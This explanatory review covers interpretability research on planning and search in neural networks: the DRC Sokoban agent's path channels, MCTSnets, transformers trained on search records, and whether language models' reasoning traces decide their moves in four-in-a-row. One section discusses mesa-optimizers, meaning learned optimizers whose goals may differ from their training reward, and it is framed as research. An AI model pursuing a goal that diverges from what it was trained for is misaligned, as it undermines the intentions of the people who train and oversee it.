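The trained agent also takes extra time without any intervention. It sometimes leaves a square and returns to it without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Half of them begin by the fourth step, according to a talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

The agent loses 0.1 points per step in this version of the game, so training should remove pointless cycles. A four-step cycle loses 0.4 points, while finishing the level earns 10. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, the cycle is worthwhile when it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

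Several experiments support the idea that the cycles matter less for the movement itself than for the time they provide for computation. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also made the agent stand still when it was about to walk in a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same route for at least 30 steps as it had after walking the circle.

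Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these networks stood still, but the total time they spent on cycles and standing still stayed roughly constant. Accidental wandering wouldn't explain why standing still replaced cycles, although the researchers think a small fraction of the cycles are accidents.

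### What the test can and can't show

A feed-forward policy network can't pass the thinking-time test because it keeps no state from one forward pass to the next, but it may still contain a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet on Sokoban and found that a probe could predict the network's box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The network formed the plan in its early and middle layers and recomputed it for every move.

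Passing the test doesn't prove that a network searches, either. A program may improve with time because it compares more alternatives, but it may also correct a single plan repeatedly. Information may simply need time to cross the board, since a 3×3 update carries it only one square at a time. (The DRC also has a faster route, which sends a summary of the whole board to every square.)

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which compares several plans by their predicted outcomes. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search in this sense. They had found no sign that it stored several plans at once or attached a value to each plan. The number of extra steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. This weak relationship is evidence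 only against a search that explores positions in much the same order as A*.

### Reading and changing the plan

The same researchers trained probes on the network's memory. For each square, one probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off it, or that the agent won't do so again. On hard levels, the probe had an F1 score of 86%, which combines the share of its predictions that are correct with the share of actual pushes it finds. It could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

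It also suggests that the cycles give the network time to improve a poor plan. When a cycle began, the plan that the probe read had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at other times. Another probe, trained to tell whether the agent was in a cycle, did poorly. The network may therefore have learned to walk in circles in certain situations without representing that it needs more time.

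To test whether the network uses the plan, the researchers changed the activations so that the probe read a different push direction for a box. The agent followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases, and many of the failures involved pushes that would have ruined the level. The success rate was 82.5% on a much more lenient measure, which required only that at least one of the three alternative directions work without an obvious deadlock. The same test on a probe for the agent's own steps gave only 7.1% and 20.7%, respectively.

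*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies similar probes to a separately trained DRC(3,3). Each probe reads only the 32 values that one layer stores for one square. It has 160 parameters, too few to work out a solution itself, and probes trained directly on the board did far worse.

Their interventions tested whether the network can build a new plan around a change. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. They added the pattern that the probe associates with "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar size.

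| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers supplied only the first direction of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. A set of stored reactions to single squares would struggle to do this. The effects of the random patterns varied widely, and the patterns worked fairly often, perhaps because any strong disturbance of the short route can send the agent the other way. The levels are also simple and handmade, and Taufeeque and colleagues needed a more precise intervention to change the network's behaviour on difficult levels.

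Bush and colleagues went further than the 2024 paper and concluded that the network searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans consists of examples. In one, the probe first shows a plan to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would leave the agent unable to reach another box. A few ticks later, the plan contains a longer route. In others, two boxes have the same target in the initial plan, and then one of them gets a different target.

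During training, the network's ability to form plans appears together with its ability to benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes could read plans from a saved version, the more that version gained from five extra steps at the start of a level. This correlation makes it more likely that the network uses the extra time to work on its plan, but it doesn't show whether the network compares alternatives.

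### Channels that store a direction for every square

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the weights. Each of the three layers keeps 32 values per square, one per channel, which makes 96 channels in total. Of these, 59 are *path channels*, which store future movements. If a "right" channel for boxes is active on a square, the agent will push a box right from that square later in the level.

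Several channels represent each direction. Short-term channels mainly hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The distinction matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then moves to a short-term channel.

To check the labels, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from the previous step, then let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the plan depends mostly on the path channels, even allowing for their greater number.

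Changing the box channels directly made the agent take a different action, selected by the experimenters, in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when using the box probe. For the agent's own movements, the success rates were 53.2% with the channels and 20.7% with the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so interventions based on it are less effective.

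### A choice between two routes

The network extends its plan through *kernels*, the 3×3 sets of weights it uses to calculate a channel's new value on each square from the values around it. The process can be followed on a small level, simplified from one in the paper, with open floor all around it. B is the box, T is the target and # is a wall. An arrow shows which direction channel is active on a square.

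```
Level      Route 1    Route 2
B . .      ↓ . .      → → ↓
. # .      ↓ # .      . # ↓
. . T      → → T      . . T
```

First, the kernels that read the board activate both "down" and "right" on the box's square. They also activate "right" on the square to the left of the target and "down" on the square above it, since pushing the box in that direction from either square would put it on the target.

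*Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen these beginnings. The forward kernel for "down" copies the activation from the box's square to the square below, where the push would take the box. The backward kernel for "right" copies the activation beside the target to the square on its left, from which a box would have to come. Other kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, so that a path going down can continue to the right. These turn kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

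Each route now connects the box to the target, and the two differ only at the box's own square. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, so a small advantage grows. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and each channel's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus half of the other's. Their sum stays at 1.02 while the difference doubles with each update, so after five updates "down" is at 0.83 and "right" at 0.19. These numbers are only an illustration, because the network's actual updates pass through several gates.

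In the level that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, two routes were equally good. The network settled on "down" during its second step because the "down" channel reinforced itself slightly more strongly. When the researchers removed the kernels through which the two channels inhibit each other, both routes stayed active.

The pattern of self-reinforcement and mutual inhibition behind this competition was complete after about 19 million of the two billion training steps, although the weights continued to grow. The researchers also found path channels, extension kernels and competition in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

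### Undoing a blocked path

Now suppose that the middle square of the bottom row is a wall too. Route 1 would reach the bottom-left corner, turn right and meet the wall. In the path channels, obstacles produce negative values. The backward kernel copies both positive and negative values from the end of a path towards its beginning, so it would carry the wall's negative value back to the corner and up the left-hand column. "Down" would then weaken on the box's square, and "right" would win.

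Taufeeque and colleagues observed such a reversal on a 20×20 level. The network built a path backward from the target and reached a junction where it could continue upwards or turn. It continued upwards because the straight kernel is stronger, met a wall, turned and met another. The negative value from the second wall then spread back to the junction, weakening the path. A path in the other direction could now grow, and it joined the one coming from the box.

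When the researchers changed the negative values near that wall to positive ones, the network kept a plan that went straight through the wall. They repeated the experiment in 512 levels at moments when part of a plan was about to lose more than half of its activation next to a negative square. Making the square positive preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between directions, which may explain the difference.

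### Comparing the parts with a search

A search needs a way to represent candidates, a transition model (a rule for what each action leads to), a way to decide what to explore next, and a way to evaluate the results and choose between them. Many searches also abandon a candidate and return to an earlier choice.

| Part of a search | What the network has | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Chains of active squares in the path channels | Well, though many are only fragments of a plan |
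| Transition model | Kernels that shift activation to the square a push leads to, and negative values at walls | Partly |
| Choice of what to explore | Growth from all boxes and targets at once, more strongly in straight lines | Loosely |
| Evaluation | Competition between directions on a square | Most loosely |
| Backtracking | Negative values that spread along a blocked path | Well |

The two routes in the example answer one of the doubts from 2024, since they show that the network keeps alternatives active at the same time. The network marks both routes as directions on one shared board, whereas an ordinary planner would store the positions of the player and all the boxes after each push. The network's routes can therefore interfere with each other, and the order of pushes has to come from something other than the marked directions.

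The transition model is incomplete for a similar reason. The extension kernels encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, but the agent can make that push only if it can reach the square on the box's left. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network abandons a route because the agent can't get behind the box. The extension kernels alone don't explain how the network does this.

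Evaluation is the weakest part of the comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the path channels to a value function because targets produce positive activations, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network selects the direction with the stronger activation. But each step reduces the total reward by 0.1, so a true value should be lower for a longer path, and the activations don't follow this pattern.

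The researchers tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and both stopped two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one still stopped two squares short, the network chose the shorter one. Normally, the network chooses short routes because the kernels extend all routes at about the same speed, so the shortest connects first.

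A network without a separate score for length could still be searching. A breadth-first search, which explores all positions one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on, can also stop at the first route that reaches the goal, and it needs no estimate of value to find a shortest path. This argument works for a single box, but with four boxes the best plan also depends on which box goes to which target and in what order, and comparing single routes can't determine that.

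The 2024 attempt to find such values failed. A probe that combined information from the whole board predicted the network's value output almost perfectly, but probes for individual squares did worse, and no pattern in them corresponded to the values of different plans. Taufeeque and colleagues think the whole-board probe mostly counts the squares the agent will step on. Such a count would predict the value of the plan the network has already chosen, but wouldn't show how the network compared that plan with others.

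### Whether the network is a learned optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a trained system that itself optimizes a *mesa-optimizer*. A concern in AI alignment is that such a system could pursue a goal different from the one it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the DRC establishes that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist, because it plans internally and has what they regard as a learned value function. They add that this value function already differs harmlessly from the training reward by ignoring the penalty for each step.

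The claim is stronger than the evidence that the network evaluates plans. In their talk, the researchers define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, but they conclude only that they can identify "sort of a value function". The difference between the network's goal and the training reward is also less clear than it seems. Since the shortest route normally connects first, the network usually behaves as if it counted steps. It preferred the longer route only after the researchers had written half-finished plans into its memory. One could equally say that it pursues the trained goal by an approximate method.

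The network's failures suggest that its planning is fairly local. In one level, the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, and 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

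A search with a poor evaluation is still a search, as KataGo's is when it misjudges a ring. The case for calling the DRC an optimizer therefore rests mainly on the procedure the researchers traced, and one experiment supports their account particularly well. The network can play on larger boards when a small probe replaces its output layers, but it fails on zigzag levels larger than 15×15, however much extra time it gets, because the activation in its path channels fades as a path grows. When the researchers multiplied the recurrent kernels by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 without further training. Much larger factors made the plans unstable.

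Judged by its internal algorithm, the DRC has a better claim to be searching than any chess policy network that researchers have examined in comparable detail. But its architecture suits Sokoban unusually well. A Sokoban plan is largely a set of paths on the board, and the network's memory has a place for every square, so a few small kernels can extend any path. Chess moves depend on which piece stands where and on how the opponent replies, and a transformer such as Leela's can't repeat its layers until a line is complete. The DRC shows that a network can learn to plan without being trained on a planner's answers, but a distilled chess network would need a different mechanism.

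## Path-finding networks trained on answers and on records of search

The DRC learned to plan in Sokoban from reward alone. Researchers have also tried to put search into networks more deliberately. They can build the steps of a search into the architecture, train a network to write those steps out, or train it only on the answers, as with AlphaZero, and then examine what it learned. Mazes, trees and number puzzles suit experiments on all three methods because a program can generate as many problems as needed and check every answer.

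### A tree search built from networks

Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, kept the loop of MCTS but replaced its rules with trained networks. In an MCTSnet, each position in the tree has a memory of 128 numbers instead of a visit count and a mean value, and training determines what the numbers mean. When a simulation reaches a new position, an *embedding network* fills in its memory. A *simulation policy* uses the memories to choose moves within the tree. On the way back up, a *backup network* updates each position's memory using the memory of the position below it. After the last simulation, a *readout network* turns the root's memory into move probabilities. The real rules of the game determine where each simulated move leads.

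The network learned from Sokoban moves chosen by a much longer search, an ordinary MCTS with about 2,000 simulations per move. Its training targets were only the chosen moves, so its ability to search comes from its architecture, not from the targets.

The choice of which branch to explore is hard to train because it is discrete, so gradients can't pass through it. Guez and colleagues credit each simulation with the amount by which it reduces the loss, plus a discounted share of later reductions. Suppose the loss after four successive simulations is 1.4, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.7. The third simulation raised the loss by 0.1, but it may have opened the branch that the fourth used to lower it by 0.5. If later reductions count half, the third simulation's credit is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Discounting later reductions worked better than counting them in full, because the effect of one simulation on much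 later ones is mostly noise.

With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of new Sokoban levels. MCTS with a learned value network solved about 30% with the same number of simulations, and needed about 20 times as many to match MCTSnet. A version of MCTS that also had a learned policy solved about 65%.

A network with this structure could still ignore its simulations. The backup network has a gate that can block information from deeper in the search tree, and the readout network could then rely on its initial representation of the root. To test for this, the researchers trained a copy with a sham simulator, in which every move leads back to the same position and gives no reward. The copy had as many parameters and did as much computation, but it solved fewer levels. The original network therefore uses information about future positions, and extra computation alone doesn't explain its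 success.

The choice of which moves to simulate matters less. An MCTSnet performed reasonably well even with random moves in its simulations, although a learned simulation policy improved it. A network can also play Sokoban well without MCTSnet's structure. The DRC did better without a simulator, after about ten times as many training steps.

### A* as a text to imitate

A network can also learn search by imitating a record of it. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A**, trained transformers on records of searches by A*, an algorithm that finds shortest paths. A* keeps a *frontier* of squares it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly explores the frontier square with the lowest sum of the distance from the start and the estimated distance to the goal. In a maze, the estimate is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls.

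Here is a small maze with the beginning of its search record and the final plan. S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall.

```
Maze       Start of the record     Plan
S . #      create 0 0 c0 c3        plan 0 0
. # G      close  0 0 c0 c3        plan 0 1
. . .      create 1 0 c1 c2        plan 0 2
           create 0 1 c1 c2        plan 1 2
           close  1 0 c1 c2        plan 2 2
           close  0 1 c1 c2        plan 2 1
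           create 0 2 c2 c3
```

The first two numbers on each line are a square's column and row, counted from zero at the top left. "Create" adds the square to the frontier, and "close" marks it as explored. The numbers after the letter c are the distance from the start and the estimated distance to the goal. The square to the right of the start looks as promising as the one below it, so A* explores it too and finds a dead end. The whole record has 14 lines of five tokens each, followed by a plan of 18 tokens.

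This kind of transformer outputs one token per forward pass, so it gets 70 extra passes before it starts the plan. It searches explicitly in its output text, using these passes to list possible squares, estimate their costs and pick the best.

Lehnert and colleagues trained some networks to write the record of an A* search and then the plan, and others to write only the plan. In more than 90% of new mazes, the networks that wrote records copied A* through thousands of tokens without a mistake. They also needed less training data. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, they stayed accurate, while the plan-only networks did much worse. The gap was wider for larger mazes.

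The researchers repeated the comparison on Sokoban, using 200 new levels.

| Network | Parameters | Levels solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Record and plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, after three rounds | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Plan only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Record and plan | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
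| Plan only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Writing out the search record mainly helps a network find the best plan. At 175 million parameters, networks that write the record and networks that write only the plan solve almost the same share of levels, and one level is half a percentage point. A large enough plan-only network can therefore amortize most of what A* does on these levels.

The Searchformer in the table is a network trained further to write shorter records. The researchers first trained it on records from a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so that it would write different records for the same level. They then sampled 32 records for every training level and kept the shortest if it ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original. After three rounds of training on the new records, the network's records averaged 26.8% shorter than A*'s, and it solved more levels.

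Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the network discovered a more efficient way to search, which could explain the shorter records. But the selection rewarded short records and optimal plans without checking that each plan followed from its record. The network could also have learned to leave steps out of the record because it now does that work within its forward passes. In that case, the training amortized some of the search. The plan-only networks show that this is possible, since they find most of the optimal plans without any record.

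### Learning from searches that fail

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used records of less capable searches, many of which never reached a solution. Their task was Countdown, in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 48, a search might try 9 × 5 = 45 and 45 + 2 = 47, then go back because adding or subtracting the 3 gives 50 or 44. It might then try 9 + 5 = 14, 14 + 2 = 16 and 16 × 3 = 48. The record contains the failed attempt and the return as well as the solution, while the optimal path contains only the last three operations.

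The researchers generated 500,000 records with 12 simple search strategies, which used rules of thumb to decide which branches to pursue or drop. The records don't include these rules or the values they produced, so a network has to learn for itself which branches are worth writing down. Only about 57% of the records reach the target.

They trained one language model with 250 million parameters on these records and another on optimal paths for the same 500,000 problems. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on records solved 51.3% of problems and the other solved 25.7%, although the first had seen only 285,000 correct solutions. It did slightly worse than the average of the programs it learned from, but those programs had a calculator and a list of the states each operation leads to. The model had to do the arithmetic and work out the states itself, and it made about two arithmetic errors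 per record.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of learning from mistakes. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, because a model that writes out a search can use thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer, while one that writes an optimal path uses only a few lines. The Countdown test also counts a problem as solved if the correct path appears anywhere in the record, so it is hard to dismiss the record as irrelevant to the answer.

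The model didn't simply copy one of the search strategies it was trained on. The states it visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first strategy, which follows a branch to its end before trying another, but the overlap was only 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical. Gandhi and colleagues then trained one version of the model further on its own correct search records, and another with a reward based on correctness and length. The improved models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original strategies could solve.

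### A chain from the goal to the root

Networks trained only on answers require a different kind of evidence, because any search they do leaves no text. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a clear algorithm in one such network, a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Its input is a shuffled list of the connections, or edges, in a binary tree of 16 nodes, followed by a goal and the root. It must output the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass.

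The network trained on 150,000 trees and produced the complete correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The researchers calculate that there are about 2 × 10²⁰ such trees, so the network can't have memorized them. Only one path connects any two nodes of a tree, so the target path is the same whatever search method is used.

The first step is usually the hardest, as in this part of a tree with goal 13.

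```
        7
      /   \
     2     9
    / \   / \
   4  11 5   1
   |
   13
```

A search forward from 7 might have to try both 2 and 9, because nothing near the root indicates which is right. The network instead starts from 13 and works backward, which involves no choice between branches because each node has only one parent.

The head in the first layer attaches each parent to its child in the list of edges, so the entry for 4 also records that its parent is 2. It also copies the goal to the last position of the input, where the network produces its answer. From the second layer on, each head is what the researchers call a *deduction head*. It finds the edge leading into the node it has reached and copies that edge's parent to the last position.

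| Layer | Edge found | Nodes at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 13 |
| 2 | 4 → 13 | 13, 4 |
| 3 | 2 → 4 | 13, 4, 2 |
| 4 | 7 → 2 | 13, 4, 2, 7 |

The chain has now reached the current node, 7, from node 2, so the network outputs 2 and then runs again from there. The network has six layers, and the first only prepares the edges, so the chain can climb at most five edges.

A linear probe supports the account of the first layer, because it can recover each edge perfectly from the child's activations after that layer but hardly at all before it. For the later layers, Brinkmann and colleagues used *causal scrubbing*, a stricter form of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with the one it produced on a different tree, chosen so that both outputs should carry the same information. In the example, the head in layer 3 should carry only the node two edges above the goal, so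 its replacement output could come from any tree with node 2 in that position. If the head also carried something else that mattered, the replacement would make the network's predictions worse. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept almost all of its performance.

This result rules out both memorization and a loose collection of heuristics for short paths. The network looks ahead, but this isn't quite search, because going up a tree never requires choosing between alternatives.

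### Beyond five edges

The network also solves most trees in which the goal is further away, by building several chains at once. For working memory, it uses input positions that contain nothing useful for the task, such as the commas. The researchers call these positions *register tokens*. Each register token starts from another node and climbs from there before the network has received the goal.

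The later layers then join these pieces. If the chain at the last position runs from the goal up to node 3, and a register token holds a chain from node 3 up to node 10, the network can connect them and continue from node 10. Replacing the register tokens' activations with those from another tree made no difference for goals up to four edges away and very little at five. It had a large effect on longer paths, as expected if the stored pieces matter only when the main chain is too short.

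The network also has a heuristic for long paths. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, since a child without any is a dead end unless it is the goal. This works well on long paths because the trees have only 16 nodes. A path of eight edges uses nine of them, leaving seven for side branches, so there are few wrong turns.

The network therefore uses an exact method for short paths, a less reliable one for longer paths, and a guess when both fail. This can't be inferred from its accuracy of 99.7%. Brinkmann and colleagues examined only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, and expect small variations for other orders.

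### Graphs that outgrow the training

In a general graph, a node can have several incoming edges, so working backwards also requires choices. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers on such graphs and found that they can learn to search if the training examples are well chosen. For each node, the learned method keeps a set of the nodes reachable from it, and it merges these sets layer by layer. If B is within two steps of A and C is within two steps of B, one merge shows that A leads to C in at most four steps. Each round of merging can double the range, whereas a deduction head adds only one edge.

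Yet the transformers had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger didn't help. Letting them write out intermediate steps didn't solve the problem either, so a transformer large enough to carry out an algorithm may still fail to learn it.

The choice of training data could be part of the reason. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which nodes are connected in any graph of diameter up to 3ᴸ (27 for three layers), where the diameter is the greatest distance between two connected nodes. Training on graphs within this limit leads the network to the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the network towards a heuristic based on how many connections each node has. When the researchers removed the graphs beyond the limit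 from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

Writing out intermediate steps can replace some of a transformer's layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies Brinkmann and colleagues' tree task with a one-layer transformer. This network has to write out the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it, so the chain of steps that took several layers in the earlier network appears in the output instead.

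*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses networks that write out a depth-first search. Two layers are enough to do this efficiently, and each further layer doubles how far the network can look ahead before it writes the next move. Such a network would combine explicit search in its output with lookahead within each forward pass. The proof covers an exact procedure with a fixed range, and the paper notes that large trained models seem to search only approximately.

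### Planning outside and inside a language model

With a large language model, a developer can leave the search to a separate program or have the model write it out. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz and colleagues (2024) trained a model for both approaches in board games. In external planning, a search program generally uses the model as AlphaZero's planner uses its network. In internal planning, the model writes possible continuations into its output before it names a move. Both require a model that can keep track of the board. The researchers report that their model does so reliably throughout a game, while general language models have had trouble even with tic-tac-toe.

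An external program computes the move from the values in its search tree, so the search determines the move. A model that plans internally writes out its search, then generates the move as further text with that search as part of its input. It can still choose a move other than the one that scored best in the search.

### Search trees in four-in-a-row

Many current language models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and in games these traces often mention possible moves and replies. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how this text affects which move the model chooses. They used four-in-a-row, the game in which Zheng, Lin and colleagues studied AlphaZero agents. Players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Language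 models' training data probably contains far less of this game than of chess, so the models have less to recall.

Twenty-seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, played 1,404 games against one another. Many companies show only a summary of the reasoning, so the analysis covers the 9,696 traces from the 14 models with complete traces. Another language model, GPT-5, converted each trace into a tree of every move explicitly considered in the trace. The researchers checked 140 of these trees by hand. Of those, 75% matched the researchers' own trees exactly, and most of the others differed by a single move. The maximum depth was right in 98.6%.

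Models with larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of reasoning effort, and it wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher level. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that more search improves play. But more effort also gives the model more text in which to read the board correctly, so the gain may not come from the tree.

The trees were shallow, with average maximum depths ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 moves and a mean of 1.78 across models. These figures count each side's moves separately. Earlier research estimated that people search four to six moves deep in the same game, with stronger players at the deeper end. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for people come from a model fitted to their choices, while those for language models come from what they wrote. Models that considered more first moves tended to win more often. Once the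 researchers accounted for that, depth made no measurable difference to how often they won.

### Whether the written search decides the move

A tree can appear in a trace without affecting the decision. Chen and colleagues therefore compared several rules for choosing a move from an extracted tree. Each rule scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row. The *full-tree* rule passes the scores of the final positions up the tree, assuming each side picks its best move. The *myopic* rule scores only the position right after each first move.

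Suppose a trace considers moves X and Y. The position after X scores 3, but the opponent's reply brings it down to −4. The position after Y scores 2, and the reply brings it down to 1. The myopic rule chooses X with 73% probability, while the full-tree rule chooses Y with over 99% probability. A third rule mixes the two, with a weight γ on what comes later, and here it prefers Y when γ exceeds one sixth.

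For all 13 models with enough data, the myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In earlier work on people, the tree search predicted moves better.

The result could depend on the features. If they are inaccurate for positions deep in the tree, the full-tree rule would fit poorly even for a model that uses its search. The researchers repeated the analysis with a more general set of features, and the myopic rule still fitted every model better. The weight on later moves stayed at zero for ten models but rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so those three may make some use of deeper lines.

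The researchers then deleted certain paragraphs from the traces of three models, gave each model the shortened trace, and had it choose a move again without further reasoning. The table shows how often each model's move changed. In the last column, the deleted paragraphs concerned the longest line of analysis for a move the model had not chosen.

| Deleted from the trace | Analysis of the chosen move | Analysis of another move |
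|---|---|---|
| The final decision and the whole analysis | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, except paragraphs about the first move only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, except paragraphs about the first move only or the reply only | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. The trace therefore affects the choice, but nearly all of the effect comes from the paragraphs about the first move. Restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's reply adds almost nothing.

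Deeper search could still matter in a way the deletions would miss. A model might work through a long line, conclude that its first move is strong and write that conclusion in a paragraph that mentions no other move. The researchers would keep this paragraph and delete the line, so the model would choose the same move even though the line had decided it. The comparison of rules makes this less likely, because conclusions based on deep lines should have favoured the full-tree rule. Even the largest effect in the table needs careful interpretation, because removing the whole analysis of a move also removes most mentions of it. The models still chose the same move in 40% to 68% of cases, so something other than the written analysis must often have been enough.

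Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the short-sighted choices. The models may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or they may have learned to look for immediate threats instead. Ignoring deep lines could also be sensible if a model often loses track of the board in them.

Similarly, a network can encode information at one position without using it there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied language models that complete rhyming couplets. In the largest Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, a probe at the end of the first line could predict the word that would end the second. The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took on the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the replacement had almost no effect, because these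 models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

A written search, like a probe result, is a claim about how a model reached its decision, and it needs the same kind of test. Changing the outcome of one line of play while leaving the earlier trace intact would be a stronger test than deletion. In four-in-a-row, the experimenter could replace a harmless reply with one that wins for the opponent, then let the model continue reasoning and choose a move. If the model acts on its search, it should abandon the move that led to that reply.
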